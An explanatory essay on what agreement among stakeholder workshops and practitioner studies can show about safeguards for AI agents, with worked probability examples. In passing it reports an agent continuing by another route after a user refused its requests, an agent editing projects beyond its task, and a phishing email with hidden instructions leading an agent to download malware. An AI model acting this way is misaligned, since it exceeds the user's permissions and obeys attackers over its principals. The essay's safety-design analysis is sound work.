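# What Agreement Among Stakeholder Workshops Shows About the Safeguards AI Agents Need

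## What a workshop finding claims

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on files, accounts or other systems. For example, where a chatbot would answer a question about an unpaid invoice with a paragraph of text, an agent can find the invoice in the mailbox, log in to the bank and pay it. Teams that deploy agents have to decide how to constrain them, and they often start by asking people. In a stakeholder workshop, a facilitator asks a group of people who build, use, oversee or are affected by a system what it should do or prevent. Even when several workshops produce the same list of safeguards, the list may not be right.

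The word "agent" has no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, lists only common features, chiefly some independent planning and action towards a goal that the user sets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria to choose 30 products. A system had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. Write access changes the safety problem most, because it lets an agent do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad output often does harm through a person who acts on it.

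A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, limit, reveal or undo such harm. The usual proposals are:

- **Approval before an action.** The agent waits for a person to say yes. IMDA recommends this for irreversible steps such as deleting data permanently, sending communications and making payments.
- **Limited permissions.** The agent gets only the tools and data that its task requires. Agents may ignore a limit that exists only in their written instructions, so the definition in *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for agents, requires separate software or platform controls to enforce it.
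- **Activity logs.** These record which tools the agent called and what data it opened.
- **Undo.** The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, an Australian government policy, calls for rollback to the last known safe state. Some actions have no undo. A person can reschedule a meeting but can't reliably take back an email to an outside party.
- **A stop control.** A person can halt the agent quickly, and the halt has to end work already under way.
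- **Monitoring.** People or software watch the agent as it runs and raise an alarm at, say, repeated failed tool calls. A log alone may go unread until after the damage.

### From sticky notes to themes

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues describe a workshop procedure in unusual detail, down to the opening script, in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). They studied an AI system that grades student tests, which is simpler than most agents, but the same format applies to agents.

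The workshops had twelve participants, recruited by contacting psychology researchers and former tutors of a programming course. They worked in four groups of three, and each group met twice, for two hours. Each group first heard a script explaining why many laws and guidelines require human oversight, and stating that people do not in fact make such systems more accurate. Participants were then asked to imagine they were tutors whose professor had given them 20 minutes to check tests the system had already marked. They received two exercises with 41 answers each. Afterwards they wrote their thoughts on sticky notes and grouped related notes under shared headings to make an affinity diagram. In the second session they built a paper mock-up of the interface they would have liked.

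Three researchers, two of whom had facilitated workshops, then analyzed the video recordings without the participants. They attached short labels, called codes, to what people had said and done, grouped the codes into themes, and merged, split and renamed the themes. This method, reflexive thematic analysis, treats the researcher's own perspective as a resource, so a published theme such as "role understanding" is the researchers' name for a pattern they saw in the material. Practitioner studies in industry use similar methods. For example, *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026) also combines affinity diagrams with reflexive thematic analysis.

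Findings vary a lot in how much of their wording comes from participants. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) grouped its codes under characteristics of good oversight from an existing framework. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed developers without giving them a definition of oversight and asked what the word meant to them. Two reports could therefore both list "approval" as a theme even if participants brought it up unaided in only one of them.

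### Three invented workshops

This case and its numbers are invented. A company plans to let an AI agent read incoming mail, answer routine questions, match invoices to orders and pay suppliers. Before switching it on, the company holds three workshops of eight people each, one with accounts staff, one with IT administrators and one with the managers who will be accountable for the agent's mistakes. All three groups start with the same scenario, in which the agent pays a forged invoice, and end by asking for approvals, logs, limited permissions and a way to undo the agent's actions.

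The company could take this result to support any of four claims:

1. Participants want these safeguards.
2. The safeguards are needed.
3. The safeguards work.
4. The four together are sufficient.

The workshops come close to settling what their 24 participants want, because the notes and recordings are direct evidence of it. Some doubt remains about whether the themes capture what participants meant, and whether a clerk who asks for approvals in a workshop will still want them by the hundredth request of the day.

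A safeguard is needed if, without it, the company would suffer a harm it isn't prepared to accept and nothing already in place would prevent that harm. The evidence for this would be incidents, near misses, trials of the agent, and an inventory of existing controls. If the bank already holds every payment to a new supplier until someone confirms it by phone, a second approval inside the agent may be redundant, however many participants ask for it.

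*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) shows that, in computer security, no observation can refute the claim that a protective measure is necessary. Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes, and X the set of systems that have the measure. Calling the measure necessary means that all of Y lies inside X. Refuting that takes one system that is in Y but not in X, and nobody can observe that a system is in Y, because membership depends on the future. A company that has run for ten years without approvals may just not have been attacked yet. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that doesn't refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary. The list of necessary measures can therefore grow with each new attack, but no observation can justify removing a measure from it.

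Stating conditions and a time limit makes a finding testable. "Approvals are necessary" has neither, so no result could show it to be false. A company could look for evidence about a more specific claim, such as "With payments of up to 5,000 euros and no other check, this agent will lose more than 20,000 euros within a year."

To show that a safeguard works, the company has to show that the harm is real and that the safeguard reduces it. That means comparing outcomes with and without the safeguard, in conditions where it should make a difference. Herley gives the example of lifeboats: passengers on ships with and without them fare equally well until a ship sinks. Similarly, approvals make no difference in a year when no forged invoice would have fooled the agent. Suppose the invented company pays 1,000 invoices a month, and one in 10,000 is a forgery good enough to fool the agent. Without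 any safeguard, it would average 1.2 successful forgeries a year, and if they arrive independently, the chance of a year with none is about 30% (e to the power of −1.2). A clean first year after approvals come in is therefore weak evidence that they work. The company would learn more, and sooner, by planting forged invoices and counting how many the approvals let through.

Sufficiency asks for the most. A sufficient set of safeguards, taken together, keeps the risk in question below a stated level. IMDA calls what remains after all the measures "residual risk", and leaves each organisation to judge whether it is tolerable. As a sum:

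*residual risk = Σ (times per year the hazard arises × loss each time × share of cases the safeguards fail to stop)*

The sum includes every hazard, even those no workshop mentioned. Suppose the invented company will tolerate an expected loss of 10,000 euros a year. With the four safeguards in place, forged invoices still cost 3,000 and misdirected emails 2,000, for a total of 5,000, so the list looks sufficient. But if a hazard that no workshop raised costs another 12,000 a year, the total is 17,000, and even perfect protection against the two known hazards would leave the company over its limit.

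The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns of one such hazard, in which attackers hide instructions in a phishing email to make an agent that monitors email download malware. At the invented company, that email asks for no payment, so nobody is asked to approve one. The log records the download, but perhaps nobody reads it until Monday. Undo can restore damaged files but can't retrieve copies the attacker has taken. Tight permissions might stop the attack if somebody thought to forbid downloads. A limit on which web addresses the agent can reach might also stop it, but that is a separate item in *AgentStripes*, and none of the three workshops asked for it.

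A claim that a list of safeguards is sufficient is partly a claim that nothing necessary is missing from it, and checking the listed items more carefully can't establish that. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues make this argument about software in general in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026). Engineers check a program against written requirements, using a model of the environment where it will run. Even a formal proof covers only the conditions in the model, and reasoning within the model can't show that it includes everything important. They allow an exception for tightly bounded problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a specification of its sums can cover all of them, but an agent that accepts email from anyone has no such bounded set of inputs.

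Requirements engineers, who study how to establish what software should do, have long used the term "completeness fallacy" for the mistake of declaring a list of requirements finished. According to *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a requirements document should be acceptable to its stakeholders but will still be incomplete, because the requirements keep changing with the software. If three workshops approve the same list, they have shown that it is acceptable but not that it is complete.

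Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A safeguard can work without being needed, if a cheaper one would do the same job, and a set of safeguards can be sufficient even if some of them are unnecessary. Sufficiency is also the easier claim to refute, because if it means no losses at all, one successful attack with all four safeguards running disproves it.

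### Agreement inside a group and convergence between groups

Agreement means that members of one group gave the same answer, as when all eight accounts clerks in the invented company ask for approvals. Convergence means that separate groups gave the same answer, as when the IT administrators and the managers ask for approvals too. (Convergence can also describe successive rounds of one panel, as in the Delphi method, where experts revise anonymous answers after seeing a summary of the group's.) The clerks talked to each other for two hours, so their eight answers were not independent, and "24 people asked for approvals" makes the result sound stronger than "three groups asked for approvals" does. Even three may be too many to count as independent, because all three groups started from the same forged invoice.

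Faas and colleagues tag each finding with the groups it came from, so shared findings are easy to tell from those of a single group. All four groups wanted to sort or group the tests so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones. One computer science group suggested a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd student answers.

Their tags also show how much convergence depends on the width of the category. The researchers found that all four groups wanted social interaction, but the groups wanted different kinds. The computer science groups wanted to swap student answers with other overseers, while both psychology groups designed an AI with a personality, in one case a penguin that danced at good answers. "Undo" could hide a similar difference in the invented workshops if the accounts staff meant recalling a payment and the IT administrators meant restoring a mailbox from backup.

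### Who can be wrong

Some questions a workshop decides depend only on what the people concerned want, such as whether a customer should ever receive an apology that no human has read, or how much delay is worth accepting for fewer mistakes. Participants have authority on these questions of value. Krentsel and colleagues give stakeholders the role of judging which behaviour is acceptable and settling trade-offs, while requiring that assumptions about the world be tested against evidence from actual use.

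On questions of fact, all 24 participants can agree and still be wrong. They might be wrong, for example, about whether a clerk who sees 200 approval requests a day will notice the forged one, or whether the bank can recall a payment after two hours. The psychology groups' wish for a human-like AI raises both kinds of question. Participants know best whether it would make a dull task more pleasant, but it would take an experiment to find out whether it would make them worse at catching errors. Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like AI may increase bias.

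Workshop participants' authority over values has limits too. The accounts staff can speak for themselves, but not for the suppliers and customers who weren't invited. People also don't always know in advance what they will find unacceptable. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a stakeholder who sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

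Most real proposals mix judgements about what is acceptable with guesses about what will happen. "Payments above 1,000 euros need approval" combines a judgement about how large a loss the company can accept with guesses about how often the agent errs and how often an approver would catch it. Claims that a set of safeguards is sufficient also mix the two. The company may set its limit at 10,000 or 50,000 euros a year, and no outsider can call either figure mistaken. But the workshops can only guess whether approvals, logs, limited permissions and undo keep losses under that limit.

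## What practitioners and expert groups have proposed for AI agents

Between 2024 and 2026, several research teams asked members of the public, developers and other users what they want from AI agents or how they keep agents under control. A conference in Singapore in May 2026 also led to ten principles for managing agents' risks. Approvals, limited permissions and logs come up in most of this work. But the researchers had usually shown participants some material beforehand, so counts of how often each safeguard came up are hard to interpret without knowing what participants saw.

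### Who took part and what they saw first

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on reducing an agent's risks. Before the interview, each developer picked the three principles that worried them most for their product from a list of eight: privacy and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; fairness; performance and testing; accountability; human-centred values; and human, social and environmental wellbeing. They then rated how relevant the risks listed under those three principles were to their product. The researchers took the full list of 22 risks from the AI Risk Atlas, an IBM catalogue that two of them had helped write.

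In the hour-long interview, the developers ranked five of the risks they had rated as relevant. They also drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and the developer adds the safeguards used against each. The interview script listed no safeguards, so developers had to name their own.

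Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people who use agents to write software decide whether to let an agent run a command or change a file. Coding agents such as Claude Code often stop to ask for this permission. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

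The survey's answer options came from the interviews, except for findings that were too specific or too hard to turn into an option. The survey percentages therefore show how many people selected an answer that someone else had given, which is weaker evidence than if they had thought of it themselves. Respondents could write in their own answers, but only 21 such answers were given across seven questions. The researchers also asked interviewees to share the survey with colleagues.

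*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops held in 2024 and 2025, with 8, 6 and 43 people. Participants in the two smaller workshops included priests, journalists, students and retirees. They heard a short introduction to AI and agents, finished a story about waking up to find that an agent had done something extraordinary or awful, and built models of agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh.

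The 43 people in the large workshop included government officials, AI experts, and people from industry and NGOs. They received a workbook based on the small workshops, placed the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, and judged whether each would work in real life. Any agreement between the large workshop and the small ones could therefore come from the workbook. Schneiders and colleagues also acknowledge that their introduction may have nudged participants. Their paper discusses how to involve the public and doesn't list any safeguards that participants asked for.

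The grading AI in the workshops by Faas and colleagues received one prompt for each student answer and returned a number of points, without using any tools, so the study is about how people check AI output rather than about agents as such. The facilitators opened the second session by asking for an interface that would make checking "easier and more fun", which may help explain playful ideas such as the dancing penguin.

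### What they asked for or built

The bow-tie diagrams give the most detailed count. Lee and colleagues grouped the developers' safeguards as follows:

| Safeguard | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Fixed steps, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Checks on actions and outputs, often by another model | 14 |
| General software practice, such as backups, monitoring, code review and testing | 14 |
| Traces, notices, explanations or source references for users | 13 |
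| Filtering of data going into or out of the agent | 11 |
| Access control over data and tools | 9 |
| Better choice of models and better data | 9 |
| Narrower tools and, for some, reversible actions | 8 |
| Human confirmation or revision of the agent's actions | 7 |
| Help for users in stating what they want | 6 |
| Easier or narrower goals | 5 |
| Self-correction and retries | 5 |
| Time limits on actions | 3 |

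Each developer drew a diagram for only one risk, so these numbers are best read as minimums. Seven developers described human confirmation, but others may use it against risks they didn't discuss.

The most common safeguard was to make the agent less adaptable. One developer had replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow, and another had hard-coded parts of the agent to steer its recommendations. Developers who don't trust an agent with a step can remove that step from its control. Guidance on agents tends to assume that developers will use one, so it seldom lists a fixed workflow as a safeguard.

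**Approvals** have mixed support. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time, while 20.6% approved requests by default. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan, in which participants could set rules for an agent in advance and chose "ask" for most of them. In another experiment they cite, by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming everything at the end.

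By contrast, graders in all four groups started by re-marking tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but later judged this inefficient. Two groups then designed interfaces with a button to finish the task but none to accept or reject individual tests, because they feared that a decision on every test would draw the overseer back into grading.

The difference may come from how many decisions people face and how much is at stake in each. The graders had to make many small decisions quickly, and an overseer could correct a wrong mark later. Among the software practitioners, 76.6% said they look more carefully when an agent asks to write, to delete, or to raise its own privileges. These results fit better with people wanting a say over a small number of serious actions than with people wanting approvals in general.

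**Limits on access** have broader support. Nine IBM developers controlled which data or tools the agent could reach, and eight narrowed the tools or the environment it worked in. One of them made sure that an agent with access to a confidential sales database could never combine it with a web search. In the permissions survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over what agents can do or reach. Some would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator ("root") rights (56.1%). Almost all (98.1%) were more comfortable with read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing to grant a request when the agent ran in an isolated environment.

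Even an agent that stays within its permissions can do things its user didn't want. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by a different route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route complied with the earlier refusals. Both cases suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. The survey didn't offer this safeguard as an option, but Salerno and colleagues recommend it.

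Logs were the most popular request in the permissions survey, at 57.9%, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. Interviewees had already asked for a record when researchers asked what they would change. Thirteen IBM developers made their agents' behaviour more visible, and one said that clients in regulated fields needed a record of every step. All four grading groups wanted an explanation of how the AI had reached its marks, which a list of commands wouldn't necessarily provide.

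People don't always read the reasoning they ask agents to provide. In the same survey, 42.1% said they sometimes stop reading it early or skip it because of limited time, fatigue or too much information.

**Undo and stop controls** have less evidence behind them, partly because nobody counted them separately. Some IBM developers designed actions to be reversible, but two pointed out that not every action can be. One of the software practitioners relied on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, but this current behavior is little evidence of whether they want a better stop button.

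### What developers left aside

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid more attention to risks close to the product than to wider harms, such as job losses and end users' loss of privacy. The most common concerns were inaccurate output (19 of 35) and actions that nobody could explain or trace (16).

Fourteen developers worried about agents leaking personal or proprietary information, mostly company repositories and customer data. One developer gave priority to personal data because clients were always concerned about it. Privacy therefore did come up, at least as a security or business problem, but the researchers found no concern for the people whose data an agent handles beyond what clients ask for. A tally that counted both kinds of concern as "privacy" would hide this difference.

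The questionnaire may also have made job losses harder to bring up. That risk appeared under human, social and environmental wellbeing, and developers rated only the risks under the three principles they had picked, which came to between 6 and 11 of the 22 risks. Developers who chose reliability, transparency and testing, for example, never had to rate job losses, and the five risks to rank didn't include them either. They could still have raised the risk themselves, but the later tasks would not have reminded them of it.

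Three of the ten risks in the final analysis went beyond the AI Risk Atlas: agents breaking their own policies (raised by eight developers), errors that build up across components (seven), and delays that build up in the same way (four). These three are better evidence of independent thinking than the other seven. However, the researchers also used the atlas to sort what developers said, which would make the other seven appear to match it more closely.

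Twenty-two developers said that reducing risks added engineering costs, and 15 said that some risks belonged to another team or fell outside their job. A safeguard may therefore be missing from their diagrams because it was expensive or somebody else's responsibility, even if the agent needed it. The studies of developers and software practitioners also don't represent everyone an agent affects. Some of the IBM developers built agents for banking or healthcare, but we can't infer from their answers what bank staff or nurses would ask for.

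### Whether anyone could tell that the safeguards worked

Ten of the 35 developers struggled to assess their agent's risks at all. Some had no reliable record of right and wrong answers to test against, and one couldn't get enough examples from the client. Others doubted that standard tests reflected real use. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers lacked reliable ways to find out whether their safeguards worked.

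Seventeen developers worried that the safeguards themselves behaved inconsistently. In a common arrangement, a second language model checks the first one's work, but the checker can also make mistakes. Six said that their safeguards reduced a risk without removing it. One developer called the disclaimer they had put on the agent's output "a crappy solution".

This limits what can be concluded from the table of safeguards. The table shows what developers thought was worth building, given their budgets and deadlines. If 14 developers add a checking model but few can measure what it catches, the count is very little evidence of how many errors get through.

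### Ten principles from Singapore

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. A companion report in the same document deals with agents. Its ten principles are:

1. Least privilege: limited permissions that change as the task does.
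2. Traceable identity: others can establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authority.
3. Auditability: authorised people can reconstruct the agent's actions from records that reveal tampering.
4. Validated deployment: the agent has to pass tests suited to its autonomy and its setting before release.
5. Adversarial resilience: the agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks.
6. Multi-agent stability: failures don't spread or grow as agents interact.
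7. Runtime assurance: independent monitoring detects when a running agent drifts from the behaviour that testers approved.
8. Interruptibility: people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions, and the agent can't tamper with the controls.
9. Legibility: people can understand the agent's plans and choices, beyond having a record of them.
10. Human oversight: people make decisions at set points, depending on the risk and on whether the action is reversible.

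The principles were developed from documents rather than by a vote. The hazards came from a report by China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), the *Careful adoption* guidance from Australia and other countries, a top-ten list by the software security organisation OWASP, and academic papers. Each hazard was matched to one principle, and laws, standards, company documents and research were then gathered to support it. Conference participants and other reviewers commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. The companion report does not record how many people backed each principle or whether anyone objected.

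Its conclusion reports convergence "within both governance frameworks and technical practice", with different jurisdictions identifying similar principles and leading AI companies and major platforms independently building similar controls. The methods section is more cautious, describing the findings as exploratory and convergence on agents as thinner than in more established areas of AI risk.

### How separate the sources are

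The companion report treats independent adoption of a principle as a sign of convergence, but it gives no test for independence and doesn't trace which framework borrowed from which. Its references and list of contributors show considerable overlap.

TC260's report, the *Careful adoption* guidance and the OWASP list are counted twice, once among the sources for the list of hazards and again as support for multi-agent stability. If a hazard is on the list because a document mentions it, that document's agreement about the hazard adds no new evidence.

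The writers and their sources also overlap. The agentic AI framework from IMDA, the Singapore agency, appears under six of the ten principles. An IMDA official sat on the steering committee, and two other IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, supplied one of the three lead writers and a member of the steering committee. The risk framework it wrote with Shanghai AI Lab appears under three principles, and Shanghai AI Lab also had a representative on the committee. These organisations' agreement with the principles is therefore not independent confirmation of them, though the overlap doesn't make the principles wrong, and people who write frameworks are an obvious choice for such a project.

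The companion report cites submissions from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity, all responding to one US government consultation on the security of AI agents. The government's request had a separate topic on threats from multiple agents. The report cites this request as evidence that governments care about multi-agent stability, and the OpenAI and Anthropic submissions as evidence that companies do.

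The EU AI Act appears under seven principles, but its support for them can be indirect because the articles cited mostly set rules for high-risk AI systems in general. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge this for traceable identity, describing the cited article as a baseline that is also relevant to agents.

The evidence for real convergence is strongest where companies have built something. OpenAI's Codex runs in an isolated environment with network access off by default. Anthropic isolates both files and network connections in Claude Code, and DeepSeek has built a platform for running many isolated environments at once. Building a working control takes more work than writing a policy, so it is better evidence that a company takes the problem seriously. These companies may still have learned from one another or from the same security textbooks. According to the companion report, its more mature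 principles come from established security engineering. Least privilege's long record in ordinary software is a good reason to try it on agents, and a stronger one than the number of frameworks that repeat it.

### What each study claims, and which safeguards recur

None of these studies claims to have found a sufficient set of safeguards. Faas and colleagues report what participants wanted and combine it with a theory of job design to produce twelve considerations for designers, such as how an interface affects overseers' understanding of their role. They expect these considerations to apply beyond grading, but say the effects still need testing. Lee and colleagues report what developers feared and what they built, but do not claim that it worked. Schneiders and colleagues make none of the four claims about safeguards.

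Salerno and colleagues mainly make claims about what practitioners do and want. They also recommend changes to permission systems, such as showing whether an action can be undone, which comes close to saying that the changes are needed. The Singapore companion report comes closer still, because it presents each principle as the answer to a hazard. It offers examples from industry as practical guidance but acknowledges that the evidence behind the principles varies in maturity. It also says explicitly that the principles aren't sufficient. They don't cover an agent that works as designed but effectively pursues the wrong goals, and following all ten wouldn't rule out harm to people who have nothing to do with the agent.

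The table below leaves out the citizens' workshops, which reported no safeguards. "Unprompted" means that participants named a safeguard without choosing it from a list, even if the researchers had asked about safeguards in general. The term can't apply to the Singapore principles, because writers compiled them from documents. Limited permissions and logs have the strongest support, because people in two separate sets of interviews brought them up. Approvals appear just as widely, but in the permissions study they were the topic of the conversation.

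| Safeguard | Lee and colleagues (35 developers) | Salerno and colleagues (107 respondents unless stated) | Faas and colleagues (4 groups) | Singapore principle | Unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | 7 used it | 22.4% prefer to be asked each time | 2 groups left out approval of single tests | Human oversight | By developers; it was the topic of the permissions study |
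| Limited permissions | 9 controlled access; 8 narrowed tools or environment | 56.1% want finer controls | Not reported | Least privilege | Yes, in both sets of interviews |
| Isolated environment | No separate count | 82.2% more willing to grant requests there | Not reported | Least privilege | Yes, in the permissions interviews |
| Logs and explanations | 13 made behaviour visible | 57.9% want lasting records or logs | All 4 wanted insight into the AI's decisions | Auditability; legibility | Yes, in both sets of interviews and the workshops |
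| Undo | Some used it; no separate count | One interviewee relied on backups and Git | Not reported | Interruptibility | Yes, by a few interviewees |
| Stop control | 3 used time limits | 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop agents | Not reported | Interruptibility | Yes, as existing practice |
| Monitoring and automatic checks | 14 checked actions or outputs | 39.1% of 115 use another tool or agent to check work | 3 wanted confidence scores | Runtime assurance | Yes, in both sets of interviews and the workshops |

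## When agreement makes a conclusion more probable

Agreement supports a claim only if the agreement would have been less likely had the claim been false. The likelihood ratio measures how much less likely:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the agreement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the agreement if the claim is false*

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after the workshops equal the odds before them multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

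The invented company wants to know whether approvals, logs, limited permissions and undo are sufficient. Say its managers begin with a probability of 0.5, which is odds of 1 to 1. A workshop would endorse a sufficient list with probability 0.8, and would still endorse an insufficient one with probability 0.5, because gaps are easy to miss. One endorsement then has a ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The value of three endorsements depends on how they came about:

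| How the three workshops reached their endorsements | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the list is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 4.1 | 0.80 |
| All three repeated one shared source | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| They endorse whatever anyone shows them | 1 | 0.50 |

The middle row applies if the shared source, perhaps a security guide that everyone had read, is as reliable about lists as one workshop. The bottom row could describe workshops where the facilitator presents a finished list and asks for comments. Experiments on shared prompts show how close real groups come to this case.

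The starting probability matters as much as the workshops do. If only one first draft in ten is sufficient, three independent endorsements raise the probability from 0.10 to only 0.31. A workshop refuses to endorse a sufficient list with probability 0.2 and an insufficient one with probability 0.5, a ratio of 0.4, so one refusal nearly cancels two endorsements. If a company starts at 0.5 and reports two endorsements but omits a refusal, it would arrive at 0.72 instead of about 0.5.

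### Condorcet's theorem and shared causes

The classic argument for trusting a crowd is the French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group voting between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes competence, meaning that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. It also assumes independence, meaning that one voter's being right makes no other voter more or less likely to be right. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time in a group of 25 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

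By the same arithmetic, if each member of a group is usually wrong, the majority is even less likely to be right than a single member. When 25 voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 15% of the time. Workshop participants may well be better than chance at judging whether an approval step would help but worse than chance at judging whether a list is complete.

Judgments are independent less often than they seem. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can still be correlated because of common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, or a hot or noisy room. The forged invoice was a common cause for the three invented workshops, and the US government's request was one for the AI companies that answered it.

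Holding the common causes fixed can make the theorem's independence assumption plausible, but it can also make false the assumption that jurors are more often right than wrong. Among juries that all heard the same lying witness, for example, one juror's vote gives no further evidence of what the others heard. If the liar was convincing, though, those jurors are probably more often wrong than right.

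Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore weaken the competence assumption, requiring only that voters face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy no longer approaches 100%. If the shared evidence points the right way in 70% of cases and the wrong way in 30%, even a very large group will be right only about 70% of the time.

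Other researchers have modelled the dependence between votes directly. In a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Ladha (1992) used the correlations between pairs of votes and found that a majority can still be more likely to be right than a single voter if those correlations are low enough. Later models allow for patterns of dependence that pairwise correlations can't capture. Some still imply that an infinite crowd is infallible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a reason to doubt their premises.

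### How many people a correlated group is worth

A simple formula converts a correlated group into an equivalent number of independent people. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, take it from work by Clemen and Winkler (1985):

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's estimates. The formula comes from comparing the average of independent estimates with the average of correlated ones. If each estimate has error variance s², the average of n independent estimates has variance s²/n. With correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, as though fewer people had given independent estimates.

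Twelve people with a correlation of 0.5 count as 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent people. Adding more people barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

Finding people whose errors differ helps more. Suppose the errors of the invented company's participants have a correlation of 0.5 within a workshop and 0.2 between workshops. One workshop of eight people is then equivalent to 1.8 independent people. Tripling its size to 24 raises that only to 1.9, but holding three separate workshops of eight raises it to 3.1. If the forged invoice also raises the correlation between workshops to 0.5, the three workshops are equivalent to only 1.9 independent people.

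Measured correlations between experts are often high. Broomell and Budescu cite figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. At a correlation of 0.8, any number of experts would count as at most 1.25 independent experts. However, the formula uses the correlation between experts' errors, and their answers also correlate because they're all trying to estimate the same true value.

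Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, makes this point and measures experts against true values instead. Across 40 panels, 698 experts gave estimates and uncertainty ranges for 586 quantities whose true values were already known or later became known. Cooke recorded where each true value fell within each expert's range and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. By the formula, a panel with that correlation would count as at most about 2.6 independent experts, whatever its size. The figure is rough for workshops because their participants propose and endorse safeguards rather than estimate quantities.

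### Why unanimity can lower confidence

In the cases discussed so far, more agreement at worst adds nothing. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that it can also count against a claim if there is a small chance that the whole procedure has gone wrong.

One of their examples is a police line-up. Using figures from an experiment, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also suppose that one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness to a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt is about 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect. It falls as more witnesses agree, to about 59% with ten and 52% with thirteen.

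Honest witnesses make mistakes, so in a fair line-up, ten witnesses would all identify a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times. In a biased line-up, they would all pick the suspect about a third of the time. Biased line-ups are rare, but they produce most of the cases in which all ten witnesses agree.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud, under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges of the Sanhedrin voted to convict. The rule makes statistical sense in their model, although they note that real judges talk to each other and so don't vote independently.

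The same calculation works for the invented workshops. Keep the endorsement probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and add a 5% chance that the facilitation has gone wrong in a way that makes every workshop endorse any list with probability 0.99:

| Workshops, all endorsing the list | Probability of sufficiency, no common failure | With a 5% chance of common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
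| 6 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 12 | over 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.56 |

If eleven of the twelve workshops endorse the list and one refuses, the probability is 0.96, compared with 0.71 if all twelve endorse it. The refusal is evidence that the workshops could say no. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* raises the same issue about climate science, where around 97% of scientists accept that humans have contributed to recent warming. In a model like this one, the few dissenters can make the agreement of the rest more convincing.

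Confidence falls only if the faulty procedure produces agreement more reliably than a sufficient list does. If workshops endorsed sufficient lists 99% of the time anyway, confidence would level off at about 0.95 instead of falling. Few companies could tell which case applies to them. The difference matters little with only three workshops, but a lot for a survey that reports 98% support.

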